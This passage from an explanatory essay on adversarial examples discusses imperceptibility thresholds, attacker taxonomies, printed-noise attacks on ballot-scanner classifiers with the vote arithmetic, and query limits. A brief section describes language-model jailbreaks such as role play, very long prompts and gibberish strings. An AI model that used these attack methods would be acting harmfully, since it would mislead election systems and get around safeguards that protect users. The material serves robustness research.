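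They also propose dropping the common radius. Under their adaptive loss, a classifier fails at an input if it gives the wrong label there, or if the ideal classifier has a constant label on some ball around the input and the tested classifier does not. The ideal classifier's robust error then equals its ordinary error, so the loss no longer penalizes it for being right near a true change of class. For the line where the label switches at 0.5, the input 0.55 gets a radius of 0.05 and the input 0.9 gets 0.4.

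Nobody has the ideal classifier for photographs, so the practical version uses balls around the training examples, each with a radius equal to a fraction *c* of the distance to the nearest example of another class. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, with *c* = 1/2, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points drawn from such balls still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided each input has only one correct label. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) also uses the distance between classes, to measure robustness to corrupted pictures in general.

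These radii depend on which pictures are in the dataset. Removing examples can only increase the distance from a picture to the nearest example of another class, so a smaller dataset gives larger balls and a more demanding test. With *c* = 1/2, every CIFAR-10 training picture would get an ℓ∞ radius of at least 27 levels, more than three times the limit at which Bartoldson and colleagues found pictures that people could no longer label. A smaller *c* would help, but choosing it would again require people to label altered pictures.

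## Where imperceptibility matters in practice

An attacker has to keep a change imperceptible only if someone will look at the altered input and act if they notice the change. Virus scanners, for example, usually run with nobody watching. When someone does look, how small the change must be depends on who they are, how long they have, and whether they can compare the input with an original. A voter holding a ballot has time to examine it and something to compare it with.

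### What real attackers have to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that papers on defences against small perturbations claim to improve security without naming a system whose attackers are restricted to small perturbations. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, which sets no limit on size. They then sort attackers by whether they choose their own starting point and by what the result has to preserve:

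- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker gets a given input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker gets a given input and may change it visibly, as long as a picture of a particular person, say, still clearly shows that person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat, or any program that still does its damage.
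- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

Imperceptibility is required only in the first case. One example of the second case is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a filter that looks for copyrighted video. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person also needs the content to stay recognizable, but the onlookers are neutral.

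Gilmer and colleagues' example of a non-suspicious input is a television advertisement that makes a voice assistant unlock a door. The example assumes that someone is in the room who could become suspicious, and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation would have little reason to mind an odd-sounding advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and they ask only that a security paper identify at least one plausible attacker for whatever rules it adopts.

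Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, asks why a doctored traffic sign should have to look normal. To the usual answer, that someone would notice and report an altered one, he replies that an attacker can wait until nobody is watching, and that a system checking millions of faces exists so that nobody has to watch. His reply seems right for a single fraudulent upload but is less convincing for the sign, because a visibly defaced sign works only until someone reports it, while one that looks normal could stay up for months.

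Borji would also drop the distance limit. He counts any altered input as adversarial if its correct label stays the same but the network gets it wrong, including rotated or blurred inputs. He would plot accuracy against the size of the change, as psychologists do with human observers, whereas the usual test uses only the smallest changes. But he relies on human experts for the correct labels, and they can't label the millions of pictures that an attack tries.

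### A small ball as a minimum requirement

Like Mangal and colleagues, Rando and colleagues regard robustness within a small ball as necessary but not sufficient, and they add that testing for it let researchers compare methods quantitatively. An attacker who is allowed to crop, recolour and repaint a picture can also change each colour value by 8 levels, so a classifier that fails against the small change also fails against this attacker. Passing the test shows much less, because the classifier may still fail on a crop.

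Gilmer and colleagues could accept all of this, because they dispute the claim that passing the test makes a system secure. But the argument holds only if the stronger attacker has all the powers of the weaker one, including the power to set every pixel exactly. That requires giving the classifier a digital file. An attacker who must print the picture and have it scanned can't control the pixels that precisely.

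### Noise on a ballot paper

Most elections in the United States use paper ballots that voters mark by hand, filling in a small oval called a bubble beside a candidate's name. A scanner then classifies each bubble as blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if the scanner used a machine-learning classifier and an attacker controlled the ballot printer. The attacker prints a faint pattern in one candidate's empty bubble so that the classifier reads it as marked. If the voter leaves that race blank, the candidate gains a vote. If the voter marks the opponent, the machine detects two marks, an overvote, and returns the ballot.

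This comes close to the tightest of Gilmer and colleagues' categories. The attacker cannot choose the starting point, because a blank bubble has a fixed appearance. Voters can look for as long as they like, and the other candidates' bubbles give them clean examples to compare. (The classifiers were standard ones trained on ballot images. Nobody attacked a real voting machine.)

Each bubble is a grey image of 40 by 50 pixels, or 2,000 values. A laser printer has fewer than 256 shades of grey and imitates the rest by dithering, placing black dots in patterns that look grey to the eye. In the 2025 experiments, the printer placed 1,200 dots per inch and the scanner read 200 pixels per inch, so each pixel covers 36 dots. If every dot is either black or white, a pixel has at most 37 shades, spaced about 7 levels apart on the 256-level brightness scale. The scanner also adds slight misalignment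 and noise, and the scanned bubbles came out darker than the originals.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, extended the work from ℓ∞ attacks to six kinds of attack and printed 144,000 altered bubbles. They also compared the perturbations they sent to the printer with the scanned versions. For the ℓ∞ attack, the two differed by 0.062 per pixel (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 16 levels, which is as much as the attack was allowed to change any pixel under the limit they settled on.

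### How six experts set the limit

Mahmood and colleagues had themselves judged that ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 were unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 on paper. Kamal and colleagues instead showed six election security experts printed samples of each attack on each of four classifiers, at six perturbation sizes from faint to blatant, and asked them to name a size they considered undetectable. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and CaiT, a network built on self-attention. The table counts the experts' answers for the ℓ∞ attack.

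| Pattern made against | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| CaiT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Kamal and colleagues pooled the answers and applied the most common one to all four classifiers, which gave 16/255 for ℓ∞, 20 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. They describe this as majority voting, but 16/255 got only 10 of the 24 votes. None of those 10 came from the samples made against CaiT, where the noise was evidently easier to see.

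The experts chose from a graded series and did not have to sort altered bubbles from clean ones, so their answers can't be used to calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate. They also knew there was noise to find, and probably saw more than an ordinary voter would. But thousands of voters would handle ballots with the same pattern, and it might take only one of them to notice.

### Accuracy on screen and on paper

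The test set had 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles. An accuracy of 50% usually meant that the classifier read every bubble as filled. The table gives accuracy at the pooled limits, first when the classifier received the altered file directly and then after printing and scanning.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ 16/255, file | ℓ∞, print | ℓ1 20, file | ℓ1, print | ℓ2 2, file | ℓ2, print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
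| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

The ℓ∞ attack made VGG-16 and ResNet-20 misread every bubble when applied to files, but none after printing. Passing the ε-ball test therefore wasn't strictly necessary for these two networks to withstand the printed ℓ∞ attack. VGG-16 still wasn't safe, because the printed ℓ1 attack made it misread 29% of the bubbles. The attacks also ignored a second network that cleaned up each scan before classification, which put the attackers at an unnecessary disadvantage. Mahmood and colleagues expect that future attacks could take this second network into account.

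The ℓ∞ result for CaiT depends on the pooling. No expert accepted more than 8/255 for this model, and its reported accuracy was still 99.9% at 4/255 and 97.0% at 8/255. The ℓ2 attack, however, lowers CaiT's accuracy without the larger limit. Four of the six experts accepted a size of 2 or more for CaiT, and accuracy at 2 was 50.3%. All six accepted at least 1, which is a typical change of 5.7 levels per pixel, and accuracy at that size was 81.3%. CaiT therefore does fail at a size that the whole panel considered undetectable, although the ℓ∞ figures alone do not show this.

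### How many votes the attack moves

Kamal and colleagues also worked out how many ballots an attacker would have to alter. Let *b* be the leading candidate's share of all ballots, Δ the lead over the attacker's candidate, and *c* the share of ballots with a doctored bubble. They assume that the machine misreads every doctored bubble and that officials discard every overvote. A doctored ballot then counts for the attacker's candidate unless the voter chose the leader, in which case it counts for nobody. The expected lead becomes

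$$(1-c)\,\Delta - c\,(1-b) \;=\; \Delta - c\,(1 + \Delta - b).$$

If the leader has 45% of ballots, the opponent has 43% and 12% are blank, the lead disappears when *c* reaches 3.5%. Chance variation in the votes raises the required *c* somewhat. In a race with 34,000 ballots, about the average for a Nevada legislative seat in 2020, the formula gives about 5%, or 1,700 ballots, for a 95% probability of winning.

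Mahmood and colleagues make the attacker's task harder in their own example. Every ballot carries the pattern, but the machine misreads only 10% of the doctored bubbles, and 30% of voters whose ballots come back as overvotes submit them anyway. (Their starting shares add up to only 93%, but the outcome is the same with the shares above.) The opponent rises from 43% to 44.2%, the leader falls from 45% to 43.65%, and the wrong candidate wins. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy, well above the best CIFAR-10 networks, would not have prevented this outcome.

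People could still discover such an attack even if nobody sees the noise. In this example, the machine would return about 1,500 of the 34,000 ballots for overvotes that the voters did not make. A pattern too faint for the voter to see is presumably also too faint for people who count by hand after the election. They would treat the bubble as blank, and their total would differ from the machine's. Mahmood and colleagues note that audits can detect a wrong outcome without revealing its cause.

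### Observers and distances in other domains

The ballot case has an observer, a distance and at least a rough threshold. In many other domains one of the three is missing.

| Domain | Who might notice | Distance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed ballots | voters, officials, auditors | ℓp norm of the printed noise | a panel's judgement, such as ℓ∞ 16/255 |
| Pirated video | viewers who help the attacker | none needed | the match is still enjoyable |
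| Speech and music | anyone within earshot | loudness of the added sound at each pitch | the level at which the recording hides it |
| Text with look-alike characters | anyone reading the text | number of characters replaced | no visible difference in the font |
| Malware | usually nobody | none based on appearance | the program still does its damage |
| Prompts to language models | usually only the person typing | none agreed | none agreed |

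Audio has the best-developed threshold for what people can perceive. In psychoacoustic masking, a loud sound makes a quieter one of similar pitch inaudible if they occur at nearly the same time. MP3 compression uses a model of this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear, and an attacker can use the same model to decide how much noise to add at each pitch and moment. Unlike a single ε, the resulting limit varies with the recording. Gilmer and colleagues describe two attacks on speech recognition. One hides a command in a strange noise that people can hear but not understand, while the other hides the alteration itself, producing a recording that is 99% similar to an ordinary one.

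Imperceptible changes are easier to handle in text than in photographs. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart have different computer codes but the same shape in most fonts, so swapping them changes the input without changing what the reader sees. A program can convert all known look-alikes to one standard character before it classifies the text, which prevents this attack except where the list of look-alikes is incomplete. Photographs can't be standardized this cleanly because small changes add up to large ones.

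Some visible attacks still work because they look too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Mahmood and colleagues mention a study in which printed glasses, covering about 6% of the picture, misled a face recognition system.

For language models, the difficulty goes deeper than finding the right distance. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should prevent, such as instructions for building a bomb. Rando and colleagues point out that a mistake by an image classifier depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting a new label is no achievement, so the attacker has to stay near the original. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was. If *H* is the set of harmful outputs, the requirement on a model *h* is

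$$\forall x: \; h(x) \notin H,$$

which contains neither an original input nor a distance. Attackers use role play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish, and nobody has to mistake any of these for an ordinary question. *H* has no formal definition either, and researchers often have another language model judge whether an output belongs to it. As with constant classifiers, a useless model can pass, in this case by refusing every request.

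Rando and colleagues say that researchers could set artificial limits here too, such as allowing only a fixed-length prefix, but that they have mostly chosen to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues would prefer more work on narrow, well-defined problems, and see the slow progress on ℓp balls as a warning about harder problems. A limit on prefixes would make results comparable, which is also the best argument for 8/255, but it would have nothing to do with perception.

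### Whether limiting queries protects

Turnbull and Čevora advise denying attackers access to the classifier or capping their queries. This advice assumes that adversarial examples do harm only if attackers can find them, and that finding them requires either the classifier itself or many queries to it.

A cap on queries slows down an attacker who can learn about the classifier only from its answers. But because adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task, the attacker can train a substitute, search on it without a cap, and submit only the finished pictures. How often this works varies widely, as the 2013 experiments on MNIST showed.

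A low success rate may be enough for someone who needs only one success. If a transferred example works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, 20 submissions give a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A service can hardly limit ordinary customers to fewer than 20 picture uploads.

Some attackers don't search for a perturbation. Pirates who crop a boxing match or film it from a television screen don't need the filter's gradients, and Gilmer and colleagues say such attacks already happen.

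Manufacturers cannot keep ballot classifiers secret, because the federal voting guidelines require them to publish how their machines classify marks. Kamal and colleagues consider this disclosure necessary for public trust. An attacker could therefore search for a successful pattern on an exact copy of the classifier. Blank bubbles are also supposed to look alike, so the attacker can print one pattern on every ballot without querying a machine before election day. Voting equipment stays in use for years, which gives attackers plenty of time. The classifier is fixed first, and the attacker adapts to it. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this order matters because, if the attack were fixed first, the defender could collect samples and train on them.

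Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences and secrecy have protected users of language models from harmful content, but restricting access in these ways also stops outside researchers from testing how robust the systems are. Turnbull and Čevora's advice seems soundest for a private classifier whose training data nobody else has and whose task is hard to imitate.

### Label changes without an attacker

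Instability can matter even when nobody exploits it, because ordinary noise can also cause errors. Borji lists blur, fog and random noise among the things that mislead image networks, and adds that training on one kind of noise does not reliably help with another. Small compression errors will rarely change the label of a clear photograph, since random noise has to be much larger than an attack to cross the same boundary. They matter more for inputs already near the boundary, especially if nobody reviews the decision. For example, an upload filter might accept a photograph and then block a recompressed copy.

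Ordinary noise can have a large effect on how accurately classifiers read ballots. Most of Mahmood and colleagues' classifiers read over 99% of unaltered bubbles correctly from files, but accuracy fell below 90% after printing and scanning, until they added a network to clean the scans. In experiments by Kamal and colleagues, four classifiers misread 2.8% to 6.4% of unaltered printed bubbles before the scans were cleaned and 0.6% to 2.8% afterward.

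Error rates like these don't necessarily change who wins. If the machine misreads blank bubbles equally often for both candidates, the lead shrinks slightly but the same candidate stays ahead. An error that favours one side could change the result, such as when a dirty roller leaves a streak through the same candidate's bubble on every sheet. Errors could also concentrate in places that lean towards one candidate, because towns that run out of ballots print more on their own equipment.

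Voters themselves produce borderline inputs, such as ticks, crosses and accidental pen marks. The SVM in the 2026 study recognised every filled bubble but only 75.7% of computer-generated crosses, while the other classifiers recognised 94% to 96% of the crosses. A faint cross close to the decision boundary might get one label on the first scan and another in a recount. For such marks, the chance of a misreading with the actual printer and scanner is more informative than the worst case in a ball. Rules for interpreting these marks also differ from place to place, so some marks have no agreed correct label.
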